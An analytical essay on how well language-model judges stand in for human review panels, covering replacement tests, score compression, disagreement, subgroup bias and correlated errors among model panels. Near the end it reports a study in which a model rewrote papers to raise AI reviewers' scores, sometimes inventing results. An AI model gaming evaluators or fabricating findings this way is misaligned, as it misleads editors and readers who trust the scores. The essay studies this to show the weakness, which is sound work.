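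Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only if human agreement is at least 0.2. In their simulations, a model that gave random scores never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but it usually passed when agreement was below 0.05. Agreement among journal reviewers is close to the 0.2 minimum, judging by the averages of 0.17 to 0.34 that Bornmann and colleagues found.

### How often models pass

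The AltRA-Test seems to work well when there are right answers to check it against. In simulations with 200 items, it passed 98% of the models that were more accurate than the people, and about 1% of those that were less accurate. On a set of labelled photographs, people identified the object correctly 94% of the time on average. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

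Omar and colleagues then ran the test on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, with 18 models. Under the default prompt, which asked for some reasoning before the answer, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs (35.3%). With the best prompt for each model and dataset, they passed in 95 pairs (47.3%).

The higher figure is slightly inflated because trying up to five prompts and keeping the best gives a model several chances to pass by luck. The test's protection against false passes holds only if the user chose the prompt beforehand. An editor could avoid this problem by choosing the prompt on one batch of submissions and testing it on another.

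The task mattered more than the model or the prompt. Every model passed at working out a restaurant's star rating from a written review, but none passed at rating how persuasive an argument was. Replacing one of the three raters on the persuasiveness task with Gemini 3.1 Pro cut agreement from 0.31 to 0.06 under the default prompt. On the quality of summaries, the same model raised agreement from 0.60 to 0.65. These two tasks are among the closest in the collection to what an editor does. But none of the datasets involved whole papers or stories, so a model that passed on one of them might still fail on an editor's task.

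A model can fail the test and still rank stories well. Krippendorff's alpha treats a constant difference as disagreement, so a model that puts every story in the same order as the readers but scores each one two points lower could fail. On the persuasiveness task, giving GPT-5.6 Terra five rated examples raised the mixed panel's agreement from 0.18 to 0.27. The model still failed, but this may have been partly because it had lacked information about how the raters used the scale. Editors who need only a ranking could convert all the scores to ranks before running a replacement test, as Calderon and colleagues suggest for their own test.

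The test takes fairly little work. Models that passed with 300 items needed a median of 111, and Omar and colleagues recommend at least 100. If the editor with 1,000 submissions sent 100 of them to three readers each, the reading would take about 190 hours at the Volkswagen panel's pace, a tenth of the time three readers would need for all 1,000. Accept-or-reject verdicts contain less information than scores, so a test that uses them needs more items.

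The two replacement tests often disagree. Omar and colleagues compared them in 94 cases where both could run, and the tests gave the same verdict in 68. Since each test passed a little under half of the models, they would have agreed in about 47 cases by chance. On detecting irony, the AltRA-Test passed nine models and the older test passed none. On judging whether chatbot conversations were safe, the AltRA-Test passed four and the older test nine. These tasks have no right answers, so nobody can tell which test was correct. A claim that a model "passed a replacement test" therefore needs to name the test and the margin.

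### What a pass leaves open

Both tests replace one rater and keep the others, so passing doesn't show that a model can replace the whole panel. If readers' reliability is 0.2 and a model is exactly as good as one of them, the model alone will find about 11 of the best 50 submissions, while three readers will find about 18. Three copies of the same model would agree perfectly but still find about 11.

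Some results hint that a model can be worth more than one reader. In 49 of the 71 passes under the default prompt, swapping in the model raised the panel's agreement. But a yes-or-no test doesn't measure how many readers a model is worth. To drop the panel, an editor would need evidence that the model does as well as the average of three people, a much higher standard than matching one of them.

A pass also doesn't show that the experts are right. If the readers and the model all overrate fashionable topics, they will agree closely, and no test based only on their scores can reveal the mistake. A model can also be less likely to pass because it is right where the panel is wrong. When Omar and colleagues simulated people who leaned towards the same wrong answers, more accurate models passed 91% of the time if they didn't share that bias, compared with 100% if they did.

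Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge on their test always gives the panel's mean score, or its majority vote if the task uses categories instead of numbers. Suppose two readers give a story 8 and 9, and a third gives it 1 after recognising the plot from a published novel. A model that gives the story an 8 beats the third reader on it, even though only the third reader noticed the plagiarism.

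A model can also pass too easily if the raters are weak. It might replace bored or unqualified readers very well, so Calderon and colleagues ask users to describe the raters and report how well they agreed. Even a model that passes with the whole group can match some of its members poorly, so Omar and colleagues offer a variant that tests subgroups separately.

### Finding the top 5%

A random sample of 100 submissions contains only about five of the best 50. A replacement test or an overall correlation therefore mostly measures how the model treats ordinary and weak submissions, while the editor cares most about the few at the top.

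In 1939 the psychologists H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables to help employers judge how useful a hiring test would be. The tables show what share of the people hired will do well, given the test's correlation with later performance, the share of applicants hired and the share who would do well if everyone were hired. The method works equally well for 1,000 submissions, with the panel's favourites in place of good employees. The figures below assume that the scores follow a bell curve.

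| Correlation with the panel mean | Panel's top 50 that the model also puts in its top 50 | Panel's top 250 that the model also puts in its top 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 12 (24%) | about 120 (48%) |
| 0.8 | about 25 (49%) | about 169 (68%) |
| 0.9 | about 32 (64%) | about 193 (77%) |

A model whose scores correlate at 0.8 with the panel's would miss half of the panel's top 5%, or 25 of the top 50 in a pool of 1,000 submissions. Much of that correlation comes from separating bad submissions from decent ones, which is fairly easy. The top submissions are harder to rank because their scores are close together. On a bell curve, the 50th and 100th best are only about 0.36 standard deviations apart, while the model typically misjudges the panel's score by about 0.6 standard deviations. Among the panel's top 100 alone, the correlation would fall to about 0.48. Still, about 19 of the 25 missed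 submissions would be in the model's top 200.

The real number could be lower if a model is particularly poor at judging the best work. One reason to worry about this is that GPT-5 Pro's scores bunch toward the middle. Another is that the three models in Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's comparison told accepted papers from rejected ones but didn't separate talks from posters. But philosophybear's models put four of the five finalists in their top five, when we would expect two or three from a correlation of 0.76. With only five finalists, that could easily be luck.

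Before rejecting a model for missing half of a panel's choices, the editor should check how well other people would reproduce the same list. If a single reader's reliability is 0.2 and the panel has three members, one extra reader would match about 7 of the panel's 50 choices. A second panel of three would match about 10, and a judge that read the shared signal perfectly would match about 18. A model that matched 12 would therefore do slightly better than a second panel, even though 12 out of 50 seems poor without that comparison.

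Even a perfect judge would reach only about 0.65 against such a panel, and the editor would need about eight readers per submission to make 0.8 a realistic target. If a model did reach 0.8 against three readers who barely agreed with one another, the editor should check whether the readers had seen the model's scores before giving their own, or whether the model had already seen the panel's results.

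## Whether models capture a group's consensus or only its average tendencies

Even a model that predicted every panel mean perfectly could hide disagreement that an editor needs to know about. Suppose ten readers score two essays from 1 to 9. All ten give the first essay a 5, while five give the second a 9 and five give it a 1. Both means are 5, so the model gives the essays the same score. An editor who relied on it would turn both down without learning that half the panel loved the second.

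The editor may well want the second essay, because subscribers don't have to like everything in a magazine and probably remember the essays they loved better than the ones they didn't mind. No subscriber would love anything in an issue of ten essays like the first. If the issue instead had ten like the second, and each divided subscribers in a different way, the average subscriber would love five and only about one in 1,000 would love none.

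Ten readers may give an essay a mean score of 5 even though five of them gave it a 1. If those five noticed that the author had invented a source, all ten would probably settle on 1 after talking for five minutes. If the five just hate footnotes, talking may change nothing. The mean is 5 in both cases, so to tell them apart, an editor needs to know how readers would divide and what they would conclude after hearing each other's reasons.

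Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, propose a simple measure of division that they call the opposition index:

2 × min(*L*, *H*) × (1 − *M*)

Here *L*, *M* and *H* are the shares of readers who give low, middling and high scores. The index is 0 for the first essay and 1 for the second. If the ten scores were spread evenly from 3 to 7, and only the 3s counted as low and only the 7s as high, the index would be 0.16. An editor can calculate the index from the readers' scores, but not from the output of a model that returns one number per essay.

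### Scores near the middle

GPT-5 Pro's scores for The Unjournal's papers followed the experts' scores fairly well between about 40 and 80 out of 100. When the experts rated a paper very high or very low, the model usually gave a score closer to the middle. Klotzbücher and colleagues think this probably happens because training discourages models from giving extreme answers.

Even good forecasts show some compression, because staying near the average reduces error when the forecaster is unsure. Suppose panel means have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the information a model gets from the text correlates with them at 0.5. The forecasts with the smallest average squared error then have a standard deviation of only 1 point. The Volkswagen reviewers did something similar when they predicted one another's scores. GPT-5 Pro's scores tracked the distances between the experts' means so weakly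 that ideal forecasts based on the same information would have had only about a third of the experts' spread.

This kind of compression doesn't change a ranking. If a model turns every 9 into a 7 and every 1 into a 3, the editor can stretch the scores back out. But if it turns different scores into the same score, the editor can't recover the difference. In *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 58 journal articles from 1 to 4, 30 times each. When given the articles as PDFs, it gave a 3 in 95% of the runs. Instructions don't reliably fix this. In the essay contest, philosophybear told the models to use the full range and called clustering between 5 and 7 a scoring error, but neither model complied, and Opus was the worse of the two.

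Models can also compress scores more at the low end of the scale than at the high end. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found that models gave at least a 3 to papers that human reviewers gave an average of 2.5 or less. The models inflated scores less for papers that people rated 7 or above. An editor looking for the top 5% can tolerate this bias, but it makes the models unsuitable for a funder trying to screen out the weakest proposals.

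Compressed scores also don't indicate that people will disagree. The Unjournal asks for a 90% interval around each score, and GPT-5 Pro's intervals were narrower than the experts', even though two experts could differ by 30 or 40 points on the same paper.

An editor could instead ask the model directly how readers will split. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models what share of people would apply a label such as "hate speech" to a text. They compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models, which developers had trained on problems with a single right answer. On texts where at least a third of people took the minority view, the reasoning models came closer to the real split in only 18% of matched comparisons. On a random sample of texts, they came closer in 62%. Training on problems with a single right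 answer may make a model worse at predicting disagreement. The models were DeepSeek-R1 and related models from early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Ni and colleagues also compared asking the model for a percentage with running it ten times and counting its answers. On the divided texts, asking for a percentage gave the better forecast in 98% of comparisons. So an editor who runs a model ten times and gets a 5 every time shouldn't conclude that ten readers would agree.

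Smaller models also have trouble with divided opinion. Zhang and Çöltekin trained some to predict how much people would disagree about whether online comments were offensive, hateful or toxic. The predictions correlated with the actual variance at about 0.3 to 0.45. The models did worst on comments that split people into opposing camps, and often underestimated the disagreement. One such comment criticised men who insult their girlfriends. Three raters found it inoffensive and two found it offensive, perhaps because it repeated the insults.

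LLM judges also match people best where people agree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation. On a rating scale, the judge scored 0.63 out of 1 where all five agreed, and 0.34 where the most common rating had only a plurality. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because no single answer can match five people who disagree.

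A model's hesitation is hard to interpret. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) compared models with three human annotators. For most models, the most common mismatch was answering "Unknown/Hard to Say" where a person had taken a side. The paper treats this as a mild error, since the model hadn't taken the opposite side, and it found that models hesitated on the same kinds of question as people. But "hard to say" could mean either that readers wouldn't care either way or that they would disagree strongly.

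### Agreement among models and agreement with people

On matters of taste, models may not match even people's average preferences, as they roughly have in the results so far. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, used 1,182 answers to questions about health, money and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five models, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored every answer on three criteria. One was task quality, which raters could check against specific requirements. Mukherjee and colleagues class the other two, linguistic acceptability and hallucinations (made-up content), as subjective.

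| Average correlation between | Task quality | Linguistic acceptability | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.474 | 0.357 | 0.364 |
| Two models | 0.530 | 0.356 | 0.349 |
| A person and a model | 0.418 | 0.207 | 0.239 |
| Person and model, as a share of the human level | 88% | 58% | 66% |

On the subjective criteria, the models agreed with one another about as much as people did, but agreed with people much less. Every agreement figure compares two individual raters, so the models were not compared with a panel mean, which is easier to match.

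Under the simple score model, if two people correlate at 0.357 on linguistic acceptability, each correlates at about 0.60 (the square root) with the signal that people share. A model correlates with a person at 0.207, so its correlation with that signal is 0.207/0.60, or about 0.35. If the models had only that signal in common, two of them would correlate at about 0.12 (0.35 squared), but they correlate at 0.356. By this estimate, about two-thirds of the agreement between models comes from scoring patterns that they share with each other but not with people. On task quality, the share is about 30%.

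Mukherjee and colleagues turn these correlations into angles. They subtract a judge's average from each of that judge's scores and treat the resulting list of numbers as an arrow. If two judges rate the same answers above and below average, in the same proportions, their arrows point the same way and the angle between them is 0°. If their scores are uncorrelated, the angle is 90°. The cosine of the angle is the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60°.

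Mukherjee and colleagues set one person aside and measured how far that person and each model were from the mean of the other two people. On task quality, people were 56.4° from that mean and the models 60.7°, though the best model was slightly closer than a person. On the two subjective criteria, people were about 64° away and the models 73° to 75°, and no model was as close as a person.

The length of the arrow shows how widely a judge spreads the scores. If a judge replaces scores of 4, 5 and 6 with 1, 5 and 9, the arrow becomes four times as long but points in the same direction. Fine-tuning had a similar effect when Mukherjee and colleagues used human ratings of health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam to train three open models. The spread of the models' scores rose from about a third of the human spread to slightly more than it, but their angle to the human scores only fell from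 87.7° to 87.1°.

Most of the change from training moved scores in ways unrelated to people's judgments, and part of it exaggerated the models' existing ranking of the answers. At most 3.5% of the change, measured in squared distance, was in the direction of the human scores, raising the answers people liked and lowering the rest. An editor who corrects a model's tendency to score near the middle of the scale may therefore get scores whose spread looks much more human but which match people's judgments hardly any better.

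The training result is weaker evidence against the model than it looks. The health ratings came from 15 people, but the dataset merged their scores, so nobody can calculate how well they agreed. If they barely agreed, no amount of training could have reduced the angle much.

The main comparison also has limits. It treats only one criterion as checkable, though whether an answer contains made-up content seems fairly checkable too. The gap between the models' agreement with one another and their agreement with people nearly disappeared in Telugu but was large in Bengali. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model reading English short stories might do much better. An editor with three readers per submission can run the same comparison on any model.

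### A forecast of the readers' votes

In a variant of the contest experiment, philosophybear asked Opus to predict how Astral Codex Ten readers would vote rather than judge the essays' quality. Opus wrote about 120 words on how that audience would receive each essay and then scored its likely result.

The correlation with the readers' ratings was 0.82, up from 0.76 in the main experiment. It was also higher than the correlation for Opus alone when judging quality, though by philosophybear's best analysis a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. philosophybear estimates that the forecast is worth about eight randomly chosen readers, but it would be worth only two or three if single readers were as reliable as philosophybear assumes elsewhere in the post.

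When Opus predicted the readers' votes, it also tended to favor stereotypically masculine essays, though it had shown no detectable lean either way when judging quality. philosophybear had Claude Sonnet, another Anthropic model, rate how stereotypically masculine or feminine each essay was. Opus's predictions correlated with masculinity at about 0.35, while the readers' actual ranking showed no such pattern. With 57 essays, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.56, and philosophybear tried many such comparisons, so the result may not hold up in another contest.

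philosophybear's explanation is that the model over-psychologised the crowd. It seems to have started with a picture of the typical reader of a rationalist blog and then marked essays up for suiting that person. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it named the audience and asked what would appeal to it or alienate it. Opus also reasoned before scoring in this variant but not in the original, so the experiment can't show which change caused the lean.

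A model can get better at predicting a group's judgments overall while getting worse at predicting them for one kind of work. An editor who looked only at the correlations would choose the vote-predicting version without noticing that it favors masculine submissions. If a model's scores correlate at 0.35 with masculinity, about three-quarters of its top 50 out of 1,000 submissions will be more masculine than the typical submission, compared with about half in an unbiased selection.

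philosophybear isn't sure that an even higher correlation with the votes would be desirable. A more interesting target, in philosophybear's view, would be the ratings of 10 to 20 people whose collective judgment the readers would trust more than their own. That is closer to a consensus, since it depends on what the readers would accept and not just on how they happened to vote.

### Passing overall but failing a group

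A panel can also contain a minority with its own standards. Omar and colleagues warn that a model can pass their replacement test, the AltRA-Test, without matching such a minority. The test replaces a randomly chosen rater with the model, and that rater usually belongs to the larger group. When they simulated two groups with different right answers, a model that followed the larger group usually passed.

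One remedy is to run the test separately within each group. Omar and colleagues tried this on safety ratings of chatbot conversations, using the dataset's 13 overlapping groups of raters, which were based on age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when tested against the whole pool of raters, but only one of them, Gemma 3 12B, passed in every group. The other three, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two GPT-5.6 models, failed among Latinx raters.

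If each of the 13 tests wrongly failed 2% of good models, as in the simulations, and the tests were independent, a good model would fail at least one of them almost a quarter of the time. One failure is therefore weak evidence against a model, but three models failing in the same group is harder to explain by chance. Unusually noisy ratings from that group could also produce this pattern.

The group test needs at least three ratings per item from each group. An editor who wanted a model to satisfy both specialists and general readers would need six readers for each of 100 test submissions. At the Volkswagen panel's pace, that would take about 390 hours of reading, twice as much as the ordinary test.

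Omar and colleagues also offer a version for panels without group labels, which fails a model if it raises the panel's agreement by more than the margin. Too much agreement counts against a model because one that always sides with the majority makes a divided panel look united. This makes it harder for an editor to find an essay that some panelists scored 9 and others scored 1.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that individual models generally agreed more closely with the majority vote of human coders than with individual coders. It adds that higher agreement with the majority doesn't necessarily mean more accurate labels, because a majority can override a defensible minority reading.

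### Department averages and single articles

The largest tests of model scores use a different kind of average and are easy to misread. In the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's national assessment of university research, two experts score each submitted article from one to four stars. For the 2021 round, the organisers destroyed the individual article scores and published only the results for each department.

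Thelwall (2025), in *In which fields do ChatGPT 4o scores align better than citations*, gave ChatGPT 4o the titles and abstracts of 107,212 of these articles and averaged five scores for each. These averages had a correlation of 0.42 with the REF results, compared with 0.22 for a citation-based indicator. But the REF result used for each article was the average score of all its department's journal articles.

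Suppose a department submitted four articles, and the experts gave two of them four stars and the others two stars. The target for all four is then the average, three stars. A judge that scored every article correctly would appear to be wrong each time, while one that recognised a three-star department but couldn't tell its articles apart would appear to be perfect.

Thelwall had seen the individual scores before the organisers destroyed them, and had used them to calculate the highest correlation that a perfect judge of articles could reach in each field. ChatGPT exceeded that maximum in one field. Thelwall suggests that ChatGPT may sometimes be better at recognising good departments than good articles, for example because strong departments specialise in topics that ChatGPT rates highly.

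An editor therefore can't use the 0.42 correlation to judge how well ChatGPT would pick the best 50 of 1,000 articles. The true correlation with experts' scores for single articles could be higher, because using department averages lowers the measured correlation, or lower, if ChatGPT was partly recognising departments. The result is more useful to a funder that wants to compare departments.

Later work has used scores for individual articles, but not from a panel. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) adds article-level scores as a second target beside the department averages. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) uses scores for 500 articles in each of six fields. One researcher produced all of these scores by estimating what the REF would have given, so a model that matches them may not match an actual panel.

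The REF also asks each department for a statement about its research environment, such as its funding and support for staff. Here the experts and the model scored the same document. Thelwall's *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (2025) found correlations between their scores above 0.7 in 14 of 34 fields and between 0.6 and 0.7 in another 13, but Thelwall doubted that anyone would think this close enough to hand the task to a model.

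### What discussion adds

Studies of LLM judges often report agreement with a "human consensus" even though the raters never talked to each other. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), the consensus is the median of three annotators' ratings. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), an error counts as a consensus error if two people flagged it without seeing each other's answers. Both are sensible ways to reduce noise, but neither shows what the raters would have concluded after discussing their answers.

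Panel members' scores usually move closer together after discussion. *NIH peer review*, a study of grant reviewing at the US National Institutes of Health, found that reviewers' scores varied considerably less after discussion. Reviewers give an overall score and separate scores for individual criteria, and only 43% of those who changed their overall score made matching changes to their criterion scores. The others may have weighed the same strengths and weaknesses differently after hearing from colleagues, or they may just have gone along with the group.

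Discussion has a smaller effect on decisions. Martin, Kopstein and Janice (2010), in *An Analysis of Preliminary and Post-Discussion Priority Scores for Grant Applications*, describe a common impression that discussion has little practical impact, although it does move some proposals across the funding line. The final score is often still an average. According to *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, the whole panel usually scores the proposal after hearing the discussion, and the funder takes the mean.

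When discussion matters, it's often because someone gives a reason. *Review Arcade* (2026) notes that conferences generally don't accept papers by a simple score threshold, because the people in charge also consider outlying scores and the reasons given for them.

The study by Langfeldt and colleagues comes closest to testing models against an agreed judgment. It used 58 articles from the University of Sheffield's Information School, which was choosing work to submit to the REF. Two colleagues reviewed each article, and a team of senior researchers then agreed on a rating. Scores from ChatGPT 4o, its smaller version and Gemini 2.0 Flash all correlated positively and moderately with the agreed ratings. The models did about as well from the title and abstract as from the full text, so Langfeldt and colleagues call the models' scores guesses rather than evaluations.

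The written reviews suggest that the models failed to recognise when a topic was unimportant. In one case, the human review said that the results might be useful where the authors had done the study but were unlikely to matter elsewhere. The models mentioned limited generalisability but still praised the work as internationally excellent or close to world-leading. Langfeldt and colleagues suggest that authors seldom say that their own topic is unimportant, so a model that relies on the paper lacks information that reviewers have from working in the field.

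This study still doesn't test what discussion adds, because a management team rather than the two reviewers settled the ratings, and it doesn't compare the models with the average of the reviewers' own scores. *TASTE*, the test on AI safety proposals, collected scores after discussion, but each of its labels was one confident researcher's preference.

No study has yet tested whether a model's scores are closer to a panel's conclusion after discussion or to the mean of the scores its members gave beforehand. An ordinary correlation can't answer this, because the panel's conclusion and the earlier mean are usually close, as they were for the Marie Curie proposals that Pina and colleagues studied. A model that captured nothing about the effect of discussion would correlate nearly as well with one as with the other.

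A useful test would focus on proposals whose scores changed a lot through discussion. In the Marie Curie data, about 3,100 proposals received an agreed score more than ten points from the average of the reviewers' individual scores before discussion. A model could score these proposals, with its scores adjusted to the reviewers' scale. If its scores were closer to the earlier averages, the model would probably have learned what reviewers tend to like. If they were closer to the agreed scores, it would have picked up at least some of what the reviewers had to point out to one another.

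Ideally, two panels would discuss each proposal separately, because a persuasive reviewer can talk a group into a mistake that no one should expect a model to predict. If discussion moved both panels' scores in the same direction, the reason was probably in the proposal, where a model could find it too. An editor could run a small version of this test with the Delphi method, in which experts score separately, read an anonymous summary of one another's scores and reasons, and then score again. This records each expert's opinion before and after hearing from the others, without a meeting.

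## Whether several models make a panel

An editor who finds one model's judgment too narrow could have three models from different companies score every submission, then average the scores. This would cost a few dollars a submission at most, and it looks like a panel. How well it works depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

A panel of people usually beats its typical member because averaging their judgments cancels much of the effect of personal taste and chance. Majority voting has a similar benefit. If nine people each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 68% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 87% of the time. More generally, the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters are right more often than not and vote independently, a larger group does better, and a large enough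 one is almost always right.

Adding readers doesn't help when everyone makes the same mistake. If a story copies a novel that none of its nine readers knows, they may all give it a 9, and a tenth reader who doesn't know the novel won't correct the score.

Most panels are somewhere in between. The effective number of judges is how many independent judges would carry as much information as a panel whose errors overlap:

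*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)·*r*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. (In the Spearman-Brown formula, *r* was the correlation between raters' scores. Scores can correlate because both raters are right, but correlated errors make a panel less informative.) The formula comes from survey sampling. If each judge's error has variance *v*, the average of *n* independent errors has variance *v*/*n*, and the average of *k* correlated errors has variance (*v*/*k*)(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Setting the two variances equal and solving for *n* gives the effective number, which approaches but never exceeds 1/*r* as the panel grows.

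| Judges on the panel | *r* = 0.10 | *r* = 0.21 | *r* = 0.39 | *r* = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 10 | 4.8 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

The second judge always adds more than any later one. At *r* = 0.39, it adds more than judges six to ten do together.

### Nine judges worth two

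Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured *r* for nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models labelled pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with their most common answer. On 1,000 pairs, *r* was 0.391. The nine models were therefore equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent models, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6.

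All nine models were wrong on the same 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such pair. In about half of the mistakes on those pairs, a model marked a contradiction where people didn't, so the models seem to have shared a bias.

The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time. If the models had erred independently, it would have been right about 94% of the time. (This is higher than the 87% above partly because there were three possible answers, so wrong votes could split.) The vote beat the average model, which was right 67.5% of the time, but the best single model reached 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Voting helps an editor who doesn't know which model is best, because it avoids the risk of picking a bad one, but an editor who has tested the models on past submissions may do just as well using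 only the best one.

The obvious remedies helped little. Rewording the prompt barely changed *r*, and asking the models to reason before answering raised it to 0.456. Nor did it help much to use models from different companies. The most similar pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.603, while pairs from the same company averaged about 0.44. Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, but the best stable method closed only 11% of the gap between the actual vote and an independent one.

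People's errors overlap too, since a confusing question misleads many of them at once. Kohli estimates that ten of the people who labelled the pairs would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, depending on the dataset, which implies an *r* of about 0.08 to 0.16. The comparison slightly favors people, because their own most common answer counts as the right one. But ambiguous questions don't fully explain the models' overlap, since the nine models were still worth only 2.67 independent judges on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

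### Better models overlap more

Choosing the better of two chatbot answers is closer to an editor's job. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave this task to five small open models with two prompts each, making ten judges. The judges' errors correlated at 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

Three leading models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were much more accurate, averaging 92% on 400 pairs. But their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent models. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, since strong models might overlap simply because they fail on the same few hard questions. They estimated difficulty from the small models' mistakes, and the overlap among leading models hardly changed on these pairs. But those mistakes may not be a good guide to what leading models find hard.

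Combining six leading models with five small ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 but didn't reliably improve the decisions. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% to 68.0%. Both gaps are small for datasets of 400 and 300 pairs. An editor therefore needs more than the effective number to choose a panel, because independent judges can still be poor ones. The number can even rise as a panel gets worse. When Hossain and colleagues altered the labels to simulate a group of judges failing together, it rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

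They found that about 100 trusted examples are enough to estimate how much a panel's errors overlap. This estimate mostly helps an editor avoid overconfidence. If ten judges each make the same 100 comparisons, their overlapping errors make the 1,000 votes weaker evidence than 1,000 independent votes would be. On one type of question, treating every vote as independent produced a statistically significant winner in 79% of samples, while counting each comparison once did so in 52%. Using the estimates to improve the vote was less successful. When Hossain and colleagues had software pick a voting rule for eight new datasets, it chose a plain majority every time.

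### The right label or the spread of opinion

A panel of 32 models may be worth little more than Kohli's panel of nine. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used the same three datasets and newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. For finding the right label, the 32 models were equivalent to 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes.

The answer changes if the aim is to learn how people's opinions divide. Suppose 60% of people choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third, and all 32 models choose the first. The panel has the right label, but its split of 100–0–0 has a squared error of 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 0.26. A random sample of *m* people would have an expected squared error of 0.54/*m*, so the 32 models estimate the split about as well as two randomly chosen people would.

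Li and colleagues made this comparison across all the questions and found that the panel was worth 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people on the three datasets. They estimate that adding similar models without limit would raise these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. On a fourth dataset, of online comments that people had rated for toxicity, a different panel of 32 models was worth 1.5 people. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) makes the related point that researchers who use several models to simulate the public have not simulated several populations.

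A prize jury's aim is closer to the first, since it needs one winner. An editor looking for the essay that half the subscribers will love has the second aim, and can't expect 32 models to split the way 32 subscribers would.

Choosing different models helped more than adding models. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two of them, choosing the replacements that made the panel's errors most varied while also improving its accuracy. Accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, but the number of people needed to match the panel as a guide to the spread of opinion rose by 11% to 33%. The models they removed ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The top models had been making similar errors, so a weaker model that made different errors was more useful.

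These gains are probably overstated, because Li and colleagues searched thousands of panels and measured the improvement on the same questions they had used to choose the best panel. The accuracy gains are small enough that they could disappear on new questions.

### From short answers to whole submissions

All of these tasks had two or three permitted answers and a fairly trustworthy label. An editor judging stories or papers has perhaps three human scores for each, and the noise in those scores can make models look more alike than they are. Suppose ten judges with independent errors are each as good as a reader with a reliability of 0.2, and the editor measures their errors as differences from the mean of three other readers. The noise in that mean is shared by all ten sets of errors and makes them correlate at 0.25, so the ten judges seem to be worth only about three. A safer check is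 whether the models agree with one another more closely than they agree with people.

The 60 ICLR papers that Baumann and colleagues gave to GPT-5.1 and Claude allow a rough version of this check. The two models' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and at 0.15 with human scores, while two human reviewers' scores correlated at 0.18 across the whole conference. Under the simple score model, each AI model correlates at about 0.35 (0.15/√0.18) with the signal that people share. Averaging similar models could raise this to at most about 0.5 (0.35/√0.49), however many are added, which is equivalent to about one and a half human reviewers. If we instead use the human correlation from the 60 papers, 0.14, the limit is about three reviewers. The sample is far too small for either estimate of the limit to be precise, but both are low for a panel of unlimited size.

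Baumann and colleagues call the models' similarity a hivemind effect. They argue that it makes AI reviewing riskier than human reviewing, even though human reviewers are noisy, because people's biases differ and partly cancel, while models' biases add up. Much of their evidence comes from software that scores how similar two texts are, with 1 meaning identical. The criticisms and questions in two human reviews of the same paper scored 0.66 on average, compared with 0.84 for two AI reviews. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in about a fifth of Claude's reviews.

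However, similar text is weak evidence of similar judgment, and the two models had the same instructions and format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) raises this problem with an earlier study of chatbot answers. Two answers to the same prompt share a language, a topic and a rough length, so they will look alike even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. A fair baseline would be pairs of answers that express different ideas in response to the same prompt.

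Baumann and colleagues asked a model to rewrite each of the 60 papers to score higher, giving it the paper's AI review as a guide. The rewriting cost about 25 cents a paper and involved no new research. Across 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewing model, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, with a clear increase in nearly every combination. Some of the rewritten papers contained invented results. An author who learns to raise one model's score can therefore probably raise the others' too, so a panel of three models gives an editor little protection.

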